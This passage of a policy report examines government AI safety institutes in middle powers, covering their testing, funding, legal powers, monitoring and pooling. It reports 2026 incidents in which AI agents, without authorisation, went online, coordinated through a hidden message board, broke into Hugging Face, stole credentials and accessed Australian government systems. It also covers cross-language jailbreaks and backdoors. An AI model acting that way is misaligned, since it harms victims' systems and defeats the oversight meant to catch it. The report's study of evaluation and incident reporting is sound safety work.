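| Switzerland | Apertus, from scratch | One on paper | Unknown | Within Apertus | None |
| South Korea | Several, from scratch | Korean AI Safety Institute | 42 models, all after release | Some, at ETRI | Risk duties above 10^26 operations |
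| Japan | Several, from scratch and adapted | J-AISI | One joint exercise | Some, on safety-training data | None, except as a buyer |
| Canada | Cohere's (private) | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None documented | Grants to academics | None |
| Singapore | SEA-LION, adapted | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Three joint exercises and a test with South Korea | Unknown | None |
| India | Several, including Sarvam's, from scratch | Not formally established | None | Related work on machine unlearning | None |
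| United Arab Emirates | Falcon and K2, from scratch | None | None | Unknown | Enforcement bodies, but no duty to test models |
| Kenya | Unknown | Kenyan AI Safety Institute | None documented | Unknown | None, but a bill is pending |
| Australia | Unknown | Australian AI Safety Institute | Two joint exercises | Contributes to Britain's fund | None over model developers |

Australia has tested models without much infrastructure of its own. International Business Times' *Australia Lags Behind UK and Canada on Sovereign AI Capability* (2026) reports warnings from technology policy experts about the country's limited investment in supercomputers and reliance on foreign cloud platforms. These are serious obstacles to training a large model, but Australia's institute still ran tests with help from the national science agency.

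### Building models and testing them

A government can become good at testing AI models without building one. Britain's institute became the strongest in the group before the country had a national model. A consortium of British firms is now building one on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, for release in late 2026, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI capability. Singapore adapts other developers' models and has helped lead every joint exercise. The UAE has trained models from scratch since 2023 but has no evaluation body.

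South Korea is the best counterexample, since it has several models trained from scratch and an institute that has tested 42 models. Its companies seem to have learned how to measure models in the process of building them, but their engineers work for LG, SK Telecom and Upstage, so the government still had to set up and staff an institute.

Building a national model also creates the conflict of interest seen in South Korea and India. AISI could face it for the first time when the British consortium releases its model, which will have used a publicly funded supercomputer.

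### Alignment research, guidance and testing

Most of the bodies in the table have some role in evaluation, but only Britain, Canada and Switzerland clearly support substantial alignment research at home. One likely reason is that ministers can use evaluations to answer questions they already have, such as whether a new model can hack into banks, while alignment research may take years to produce anything they can use.

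Canada and Switzerland both support alignment research, although neither government appears to have published a model test of its own. This suggests that a country can begin alignment research without first learning to test models. Both relied on universities, and other countries with strong universities could do the same.

Guidance is much more common than testing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), from the Chinese-led World Internet Conference, assessed how prepared 24 countries were to govern frontier AI, using public information up to 31 August. Most countries had made more progress on institutions than on technical evaluation or on verifying companies' claims. Fewer than 30 percent of the countries had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses, or for controlling the risks of deployed systems.

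The assessment relied on public information, so it would have missed any testing that governments kept secret. South Korea's institute, for example, tested models for 16 months before it released even their names. Repeated testing may therefore be somewhat less rare than it looks, although unpublished results are of little use to other countries.

Some critics think the institutes are testing for the wrong things. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), a paper on AI assessment in the Global South, argues that they focus on frontier risks, such as biological weapons and loss of control, and have no tools for testing the AI already in use in poorer countries. That claim is too sweeping, since Kenya wrote fraud tasks for the third joint exercise and Singapore tests ordinary chatbots in regional languages. But most of the money seems to go to frontier risks.

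### Money and staff

Budgets are hard to compare because some cover several years, some pay for other work and some have never been published.

| Body | Money | Staff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year ($89 million), with another £120 million promised | Over 100 technical staff |
| Japan's J-AISI | ¥380 million ($2.5 million) in the fiscal 2024 supplementary budget, ¥8.8 billion ($59 million) in the next | 31 in April 2026 |
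| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up the whole office, plus about €3 million a year for test contracts | Over 140, including over 40 in the safety unit |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million over five years, with another C$50 million promised | Unknown |
| Singapore's institute | S$50 million grant from October 2022, shared with other work | Unknown |
| Australia's institute | A$29.9 million | Unknown |
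| France's INESIA | Unknown | Unknown |
| South Korea's and Kenya's institutes | Unknown | Unknown |

The EU's set-up figure comes from Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, and Australia's comes from hey.paris, a personal blog.

Britain has been far ahead in funding from the start. In October 2024 the think tank CSIS put most institutes' annual budgets at around $10 million and Britain's at about £50 million, according to veda.ng, a personal site. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* gives $10 million as the average budget and a few dozen as the usual number of staff. The $10 million figure is probably closer to a typical budget than to a true average, because Britain's budget alone would raise the average.

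Money explains a good deal of Britain's lead. AISI can afford to spend five months building a single cyber range and to pay more than some other public bodies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical staff at $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI and $52,000 to $109,000 at the EU AI Office. AISI also has priority access to national supercomputers, while the AI Office's plans for computing power are unclear.

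But money doesn't explain the difference between Singapore and Canada. Their original grants were worth about the same, yet Singapore ran models in all three joint exercises and Canada in none. Singapore's grant started two years earlier, which gave the country time to build a team and its own testing software. Canada also chose to spend much of its money on academics.

Japan is another exception. It helped lead the February 2025 language tests in a fiscal year when J-AISI's supplementary budget was only about $2.5 million. A small budget can evidently pay for a useful test of an open-weight model, but is much less likely to pay for a team that can test every new frontier model within days.

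### What the law requires

Very few laws require anyone to test a general-purpose model. Schwab and colleagues examined laws, guidelines, strategies and bills in 20 middle powers, including the EU, as of 30 July 2026. They found 136 provisions on evaluation or verification across 16 of the 20, but only six of these provisions are in binding law.

The researchers counted a provision only if it required a particular actor to measure or check something specific. A duty to hold an annual audit would not count unless the text specified what the audit had to examine. Each document also had to define general-purpose AI or address risks specific to it. The researchers normally made one record for each section of a document.

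| Feature of the provision | Number out of 136 |
| --- | --- |
| Is in binding law | 6 |
| Records self-assessment | 90 |
| Allows an independent third party | 30 |
| Applies to organisations that use AI | 43 |
| Applies to providers, including model developers | 40 |
| Applies to a national authority | 30 |
| Sets up institutes, toolkits or programs without requiring a test | 23 |

These categories overlap because some provisions let a company either test its own model or hire an outsider to do it. Even so, self-assessment appears three times as often as independent testing.

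Two of the six binding provisions set up institutions without requiring an evaluation. A third requires the European Commission to check certain systems built on general-purpose models, and a fourth requires audits of impact assessments for AI used in Brazil's courts. The remaining two are South Korea's Article 30, which mainly supports voluntary certification, and Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Article 55 is therefore the only provision that clearly requires developers to evaluate their models.

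Most of the provisions also set no threshold, benchmark or condition for failure, so a company could often comply by passing an easy test that it wrote itself. The provisions name 16 kinds of test or check. The most common is safety testing, which appears in 21 provisions. Only two provisions, in the EU's code of practice and a document on AISI's methods, call for human uplift testing, which compares how well people can do something dangerous with and without a model's help.

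Schwab and colleagues sort the countries that have evaluation provisions in force into four groups:

- The EU places a binding duty on developers.
- In Britain, Japan and Canada, the government builds the capacity to evaluate models and companies take part by agreement.
- Singapore and India publish methods that nobody has to use.
- Australia and the UAE rely on bodies that already had authority over the organisations concerned, such as financial regulators and government purchasers.

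Chile, Brazil, Nigeria and Kenya have drafted bills that would put them in the first group, but none has passed. Two Chilean experts told the researchers that they did not expect their country's bill to advance in its present form.

These groups are based on what governments state in official documents, which can differ from what they do. Singapore, for example, is in the group that mainly publishes methods, yet it has run more documented tests than Japan and Canada combined.

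New South Wales accounts for 13 of Australia's 25 evaluation provisions. The state requires its agencies to use a framework with questions on whether an AI system resists being shut down and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. These are good questions, but an agency buying a chatbot is unlikely to be able to answer them without expert testers.

Schwab and colleagues also found that 11 of the 20 jurisdictions had an evaluation body, and that only the European AI Office could act on its findings. The 11 include Germany and India, whose institutes were not yet operating, but apparently not Kenya, which has an institute with a permanent evaluation team. This is probably because the researchers recorded a body only if one of the documents they examined named it.

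The study has other limits:

- It counts provisions without measuring their strength, so a vague sentence in a strategy can count as much as a detailed legal duty.
- It records a body's formal powers but not its staff, budget or technical ability.
- It excludes defence and national security documents, which may cover some of the most important government testing.
- It does not record whether anyone obeys. A Japanese expert said that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", even when it has no legal force.
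- Its categories come partly from EU law, which makes the EU look more complete.

These problems make the totals a poor way to rank countries. They matter less for the finding that binding duties are rare, because the gap between 6 and 136 is large.

### Whether testers should also enforce rules

Schwab and colleagues argue that the main gap outside the EU is in authority rather than capability. This seems right for Britain, but Canada and Germany still need to build much of the capability too.

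Many government bodies have enforcement powers, but most of these are older regulators. Of the 31 bodies in the study created specifically for AI, only four have such powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the UAE and a Kenyan office so far only proposed in a bill. Britain's official evaluators have no enforcement powers, and the UAE has no official evaluators.

One argument for giving testers legal power is that, without it, a company can release a model even after they warn it of a danger. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on weaknesses in AI governance, points out that companies can also stop cooperating with AISI whenever they like. Brundage and colleagues note that even when developers cooperate, they can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. An institute that could demand access would have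 less reason to soften its reports.

The opposing argument is that enforcement would make companies more guarded. If any flaw could lead to a fine, a company's lawyers would want to review everything its engineers told the testers. Enforcement also requires fair procedures and evidence that will stand up in court, which would take up the time of already scarce technical staff.

The evidence so far gives some support to both sides. AISI's voluntary agreements have given it early access to many models. The AI Office has barely used its powers, which don't appear to cover unreleased models, so comparing it with AISI is little help in predicting what a stronger law would achieve. Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos two months before those powers took effect, so the prospect of enforcement did not deter the company and may have encouraged it.

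South Korea and Japan weaken the case against giving safety institutes enforcement powers. Their institutes cannot punish companies, yet neither has secured regular access to frontier models before release, so lacking such powers is evidently not enough to win companies' cooperation. Developers probably work with Britain's AISI because its experts find flaws the developers want to fix. Britain could damage a relationship that mostly works if it sought legal powers, but an institute with less to offer would lose little by asking for them.

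A government could reduce that risk by separating testing from enforcement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest a similar division for private testing firms: AISI would help set the requirements, and the UK Accreditation Service would certify firms that met them. Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to examine AI companies and a separate body to have the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Both proposals keep technical work separate from decisions about punishment, but neither would let a government stop a dangerous release.

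For Britain, the best arrangement may be a law that requires developers to give AISI access and to reply in writing to serious findings. A different regulator would decide on fines or restrictions. AISI could keep ordinary flaws confidential while the company fixed them, but would have to refer any finding above a published threshold, such as a model giving substantial help with a biological weapon. Companies would probably be less candid about problems near that threshold. That seems acceptable, because the public shouldn't have to rely on a company's goodwill when a model is that dangerous.

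Smaller countries may find it easier to rely on another regulator's enforcement power. Schwab and colleagues suggest that a country could keep a database of serious AI incidents, use the same categories of harm as the EU's code of practice, and share the database with the EU's AI Office. Kenya, for example, could report a pattern of Kiswahili-language fraud. The AI Office would still decide whether to act, and it might give priority to harms in Europe.

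## What these programs add to the world's ability to catch failures

Government safety institutes have found flaws in AI systems, but no institute appears to have discovered any of the 2026 break-ins by AI companies' own agents. The table lists ten notable failures from 2025 and 2026 and who seems to have found each one first.

| Failure | Found first by |
| --- | --- |
| Thai and Swedish adaptations of Llama 3 are easier to attack than the original (2025) | University researchers in Seoul |
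| K2 Think's safeguards give way soon after its release (September 2025) | Adversa AI, a security company |
| Grok makes sexualised images of women and children (early 2026) | Apparently the public |
| AI applications protect secret data less well in regional languages (2026) | Experts recruited by Singapore's IMDA |
| Agents leak private data during ordinary office tasks (2026) | Singapore's and South Korea's institutes |
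| OpenAI's agents get onto the internet without permission (May 2026) | OpenAI |
| OpenAI's agents access Australian government websites (June 2026) | OpenAI, in August |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face (July 2026) | Hugging Face, the victim |
| An Anthropic model gains access to three outside organisations during testing (2026) | Unclear, but Anthropic disclosed it |
| Agents in a British test attack real software projects (July 2026) | Britain's AISI, after three days |

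Public bodies found three of the ten failures, all in tests they had set up themselves. In the British case, AISI's test had helped cause the failure.

Ten cases are far too few to show which kind of tester is best, and they are not a random sample. Three involve OpenAI's agents between May and July 2026. The list also leaves out flaws that developers quietly fix before release and most of what institutes find in private. AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests and reported them to the developers, and South Korea's institute tested 42 models but published few results. A company that searches its own records and publishes what it finds will also look worse in a list like this than one that never searches.

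### How OpenAI's break-ins came to light

Hugging Face caught the July intrusion with its own monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine security data. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that a malicious dataset ran code on one of its machines. The attacker then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous agent was responsible, but did not know whose it was. Five days later OpenAI confirmed that the agent was its own, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says its technology, on its own, carried out "unprecedented" hack*.

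OpenAI had detected part of the problem weeks before Hugging Face did. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board and other agents going online when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board to move through the network. The staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI had misjudged how serious the problem was, so a second opinion might have helped more than another test.

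The Australian case took much longer to emerge. In June an internal OpenAI agent was trying to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament:

- **19 June:** The agent fails to get non-public data from one health agency. It then breaks into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which is responsible for the Medicare health scheme.
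- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the intrusion.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails Services Australia at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff see the email almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists.
- **19 September:** By now, nine days after the email, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office have learned of the incident.

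The institute heard about the intrusion 92 days after it happened. OpenAI took 83 of those days to tell anyone in the Australian government, so a faster response within the government could have shortened the delay by nine days at most.

OpenAI found the Australian intrusion while reviewing billions of old training and evaluation runs after the Hugging Face breach. If Hugging Face had not noticed the July breach, the Australian intrusion might have stayed hidden for much longer.

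Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident the first known case of AI hacking a government network (CNN, *‘Extreme concern’ over first known AI hack of a government system*, 2026). OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and named four agencies whose websites its models had accessed (Stanciuc, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*, 2026). At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, a model used login details embedded in a public map. In Victoria, agents used an exposed key to download survey totals from the health department. OpenAI said its models had taken no records about individual patients or crimes.

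Outsiders still depend heavily on OpenAI for the facts. OpenAI said in its September email that it had no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but Stanciuc reported later that month that the model had stolen login credentials from the Medicare portal. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Anthropic told a parliamentary inquiry that a review of its own transcripts had found no unauthorised interactions with Australian government systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). That is reassuring only if the review was thorough. An institute could check these accounts if it had access to both companies' logs and employed staff who could read them.

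The kind of early access AISI has would probably not have prevented the Australian intrusion. The agent was an internal test model without the safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and outside testers usually get a model later, when it is nearly ready for release. To catch this kind of failure in time, outsiders would have to watch a company's own training and evaluation runs, as the proposals for embedded evaluators would allow.

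Australia is considering faster reporting instead. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led a review in which the country's AI Safety Institute took part. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* accepts that developers have the clearest view of what their models do. It finds OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and method, and recommends that the government consider making developers report safety incidents within a fixed time. It also suggests exchanging staff with frontier developers. This would help Australians learn to read the logs, but reviewers who hope to work for a developer may be less demanding of it.

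The Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). But it has so far agreed only to consider mandatory reporting, so a developer in OpenAI's position could still wait three months to report an incident.

### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows when extra evaluators help and when they don't. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

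Suppose a model has many flaws, and an evaluator has a 30 percent chance of finding each one. If only one evaluator has access, the world learns of about 30 percent of the flaws.

Now suppose that five evaluators have access and work independently, so that one evaluator missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that the others find it. Each misses the flaw with probability 0.7, so all five miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Together they find about 83 percent of such flaws.

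Real evaluators often share tools or face the same limits on access. Suppose this makes 40 percent of the flaws invisible to all five, and each finds half of the rest. Each still finds 30 percent of all flaws on average, so judging them one at a time would not show that they miss the same ones. Together they find only 0.6 × (1 − 0.5^5), or about 58 percent.

| Evaluators | Share of flaws found |
| --- | --- |
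| One | 30% |
| Five, fully independent | 83% |
| Ten, fully independent | 97% |
| Five with the same blind spot | 58% |
| Ten with the same blind spot | 60% |
| Five with the same blind spot and one without it | 71% |

If five evaluators share a blind spot, adding five more with the same blind spot raises the chance of catching a flaw by less than two percentage points. Adding a single evaluator with different tools and a 0.3 chance of finding any given flaw raises it by about 13 points. Nearly all of that gain comes from flaws the first five could not find.

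The example treats all flaws as equally important, and finding a flaw is useful only if someone fixes it. The example also overstates a new institute's value, because developers and American nonprofits already test frontier models. That value depends mostly on whether the institute can find flaws that those testers miss.

### Tools, languages and access

Institutes can share software such as Britain's Inspect fairly safely, because it mostly runs whatever tasks an institute gives it. Sharing the tasks, prompts and automated judge is riskier, because every institute then looks for the same things and makes the same scoring mistakes.

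Some overlap is still necessary to catch errors. Singapore found its scoring error in the 2024 pilot by comparing results with other teams. A sensible compromise would be for institutes to run a few common tests to check each other's work and spend most of their time on their own tests. Singapore and South Korea did something similar when they agreed on scenarios but built separate test environments.

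Evaluators can also share a blind spot because they come from the same small group of organisations. The EU, for example, draws on experts from Apollo Research and METR, which already test the leading companies' models. They are very good evaluators, but they may bring the EU more of the same methods that developers already face. France's cybersecurity agency has different experience, which is probably why it thought of testing models on a road tunnel.

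Testing in local languages gives many countries their best chance of finding new flaws, especially since automated judges have made more mistakes in some languages than in others. In the example, a sixth evaluator might find half of the hidden flaws but none of those visible to the other five. It would find only 20 percent of all flaws, fewer than any of the others, but would raise the total found from 58 to 78 percent. A Kenyan team that tested only for fraud in Kiswahili could contribute in the same way.

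These flaws matter outside Kenya too. If a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers it in Kiswahili, an attacker anywhere can use translation software to get the answer. But language tests won't reveal every flaw. Native speakers of every language could miss a backdoor triggered only by a rare string of characters.

Evaluators need deeper access to find that kind of flaw. If five institutes can only send prompts to a closed model, none of them can examine its internal signals. They might do better to bargain together for one white-box evaluation, with staff from several countries, than for five separate weeks of black-box testing.

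The White House's September request to keep new models from AISI moved the world closer to having only one evaluator. However good American reviewers may be, nobody outside the United States could check their work before release. AISI's access matters most when few others have any. In the example, a second independent evaluator raises the share of flaws found from 30 to 51 percent, while a fifth adds only about 7 points.

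By the same arithmetic, a small institute would probably find more new flaws per hour by testing neglected models, such as Apertus and the national models of India and the UAE, than by testing the latest Claude model, which many others already test. The flaws in the Claude model could be far more dangerous, however.

### What middle powers should aim for

Some writers think middle powers should stop trying to influence frontier developers. Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* argues that safety advocates try to use these countries to influence American and Chinese companies, and that this doesn't work. Rules that rely on a country's consumer market work best when officials settle them quietly and few politicians care. AI is now a major political issue, so a developer that finds a European rule too burdensome can ask the American government for help. Leicht also thinks these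 efforts backfire, because they make safety look like a foreign imposition in the United States and a distraction from the national interest elsewhere.

He thinks safety advocates should help middle powers cope with AI instead. Criminals may target rich countries that are slow to defend themselves, and workers could lose income to foreign AI companies that their own government can't tax. He recommends investing in defences against misuse and in each country's wider AI strategy. If that makes middle powers stronger, they may eventually be able to influence AI development after all.

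The access disputes of 2026 support much of this, since neither the EU nor Britain could keep its access when the US government objected. The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic will test Leicht's view better, since no company has yet had to choose between a European order and an American one.

The Australian intrusion is harder to fit into Leicht's argument, because it harmed a middle power's own systems and happened during the development of a model. Australia could reduce the risk by securing its websites, as he would presumably advise and the PM&C review recommends. But the government would still need the developer to tell it what an agent had already done on its servers, so a rule requiring developers to tell victims promptly is in Australia's national interest.

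A country that followed Leicht's advice would also need testers, because it could not decide which defences to fund without knowing what current models can do. France's tunnel test provides that kind of evidence. Leicht and his opponents disagree mainly about what to do with the result. He would have the government fix the tunnel, while supporters of international rules would also press the developer to change the model. An institute can do both, as long as it doesn't delay local repairs while it waits for the developer.

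Chatham House, a London think tank, offers a wider choice of strategies in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). It accepts that countries will go on depending on American and Chinese technology, and recommends four ways to gain more control over AI:

- specialise in one part of the AI supply chain
- align with one of the two AI superpowers
- share sovereignty with other countries
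- hedge by using AI from several countries

The paper appeared in February and Chatham House updated it in March, before the June ban on foreign users. Events since then have weakened the case for alignment most. Britain had an agreement with the American institute but still lost its early access. The paper does advise aligned countries to put the terms in writing and keep enough expertise at home to evaluate foreign systems. The UAE, the paper's main example of successful alignment, had no evaluation body in August.

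Hedging across suppliers has worked better, as SEA-LION's changes of base model show, but it gives testers more work. A government that uses AI from three countries needs a larger safety budget than one that relies on a single supplier.

Countries could each specialise in safety testing for particular languages or types of harm, and share their work. Chatham House argues that countries that specialise should trade their expertise for guaranteed access to advanced models. Japan and South Korea could offer their language tests in such a trade, although neither has yet obtained regular access to models before release.

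Britain is the obvious country to coordinate such a group, since it already coordinates the international network. Relying on AISI's tests would be much cheaper than building ten copies of AISI, but the ten countries would then share one evaluator, which is the weakness in the example. The US government might also object to a British-led group, as Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute warned.

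Britain could reduce the first problem by sharing its tools and training other countries' staff, and letting them write their own tests. Those countries could then keep working on open-weight models even if Britain lost its access again.

### Pooling money and building models

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) proposes that middle powers pool much more than safety work. They would jointly fund large training runs, computing power, testing and carefully governed datasets, while each country kept control of its own applications. They would concentrate on industrial AI and robotics for places such as hospitals, ports and electricity grids, where buyers care about who controls the system as well as its price. Governments would support this market by agreeing to buy from one another's suppliers.

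The full plan would probably cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, and Brookings admits that the most plausible sources of public money would provide only tens of billions. Testing is one of the cheapest parts of the plan. Five institutes, each with AISI's budget, would cost less than $500 million a year in total, so countries could pool testing before they agree on the rest.

The international network has shown that countries can divide up a test of an open-weight model. Its joint exercises suggest that a few members will do most of the work unless the others have to lead some of it. A pooled body should probably share computing power and bargain jointly for access to models, but let national teams design their own tests, because designing them centrally would cost as much as running five institutes and find few more failures than one institute would.

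Brookings expects the United States to resist. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter about Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on AI supply chains that Japan, South Korea and the EU have joined. The draft said members could not also join "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. It is unclear whether the department sent the letter. A joint testing body would be a less obvious target for American resistance than a rival AI model, but the September request shows that testing can also cause friction.

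Whether countries should pool money to train general-purpose models from scratch is a harder question. The developers would gain skills and training data, and the model could not be switched off from abroad, as two of Anthropic's models were in June. A country with its own strong model could also use it as an automated judge, which might catch mistakes that Gemini or Claude would make.

A country that trains its own model still depends on foreign suppliers. Noetra, a Japanese project to build models for robots and industry, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, and Brookings notes that this will leave it exposed to American jurisdiction. South Korea's frontier project will also run on Nvidia hardware. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and fairly close to the frontier, which weakens the commercial case for building another model. Leicht wants middle powers to be more ambitious, but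 even he considers the economic objection to building frontier models sound. He is less sympathetic to the worry that a new developer would add another competitor to the AI race.

That worry deserves more weight than Leicht gives it. Every new frontier developer would carry out its own risky training and evaluation runs, and most governments still have nobody who could supervise them. South Korea has so far put little emphasis on safety in either of its model projects.

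The attack on Hugging Face is a useful test of how much a country gains from owning a model. The company's staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial models, which blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on their own servers. The analysis took hours instead of days and sent no stolen credentials outside the company's systems.

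A government investigating an attack could easily face the same problem. It would need a capable model that it had already tested and could run on its own machines, but it wouldn't have to train the model itself. For most countries, keeping such a model ready is a much better use of safety money than training a new one. The choice would become harder if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, because an old copy of GLM-5.2 would become less useful against newer attackers. Middle powers could prepare for that by jointly funding one open-weight model for defence and having several institutes test it before they need it.
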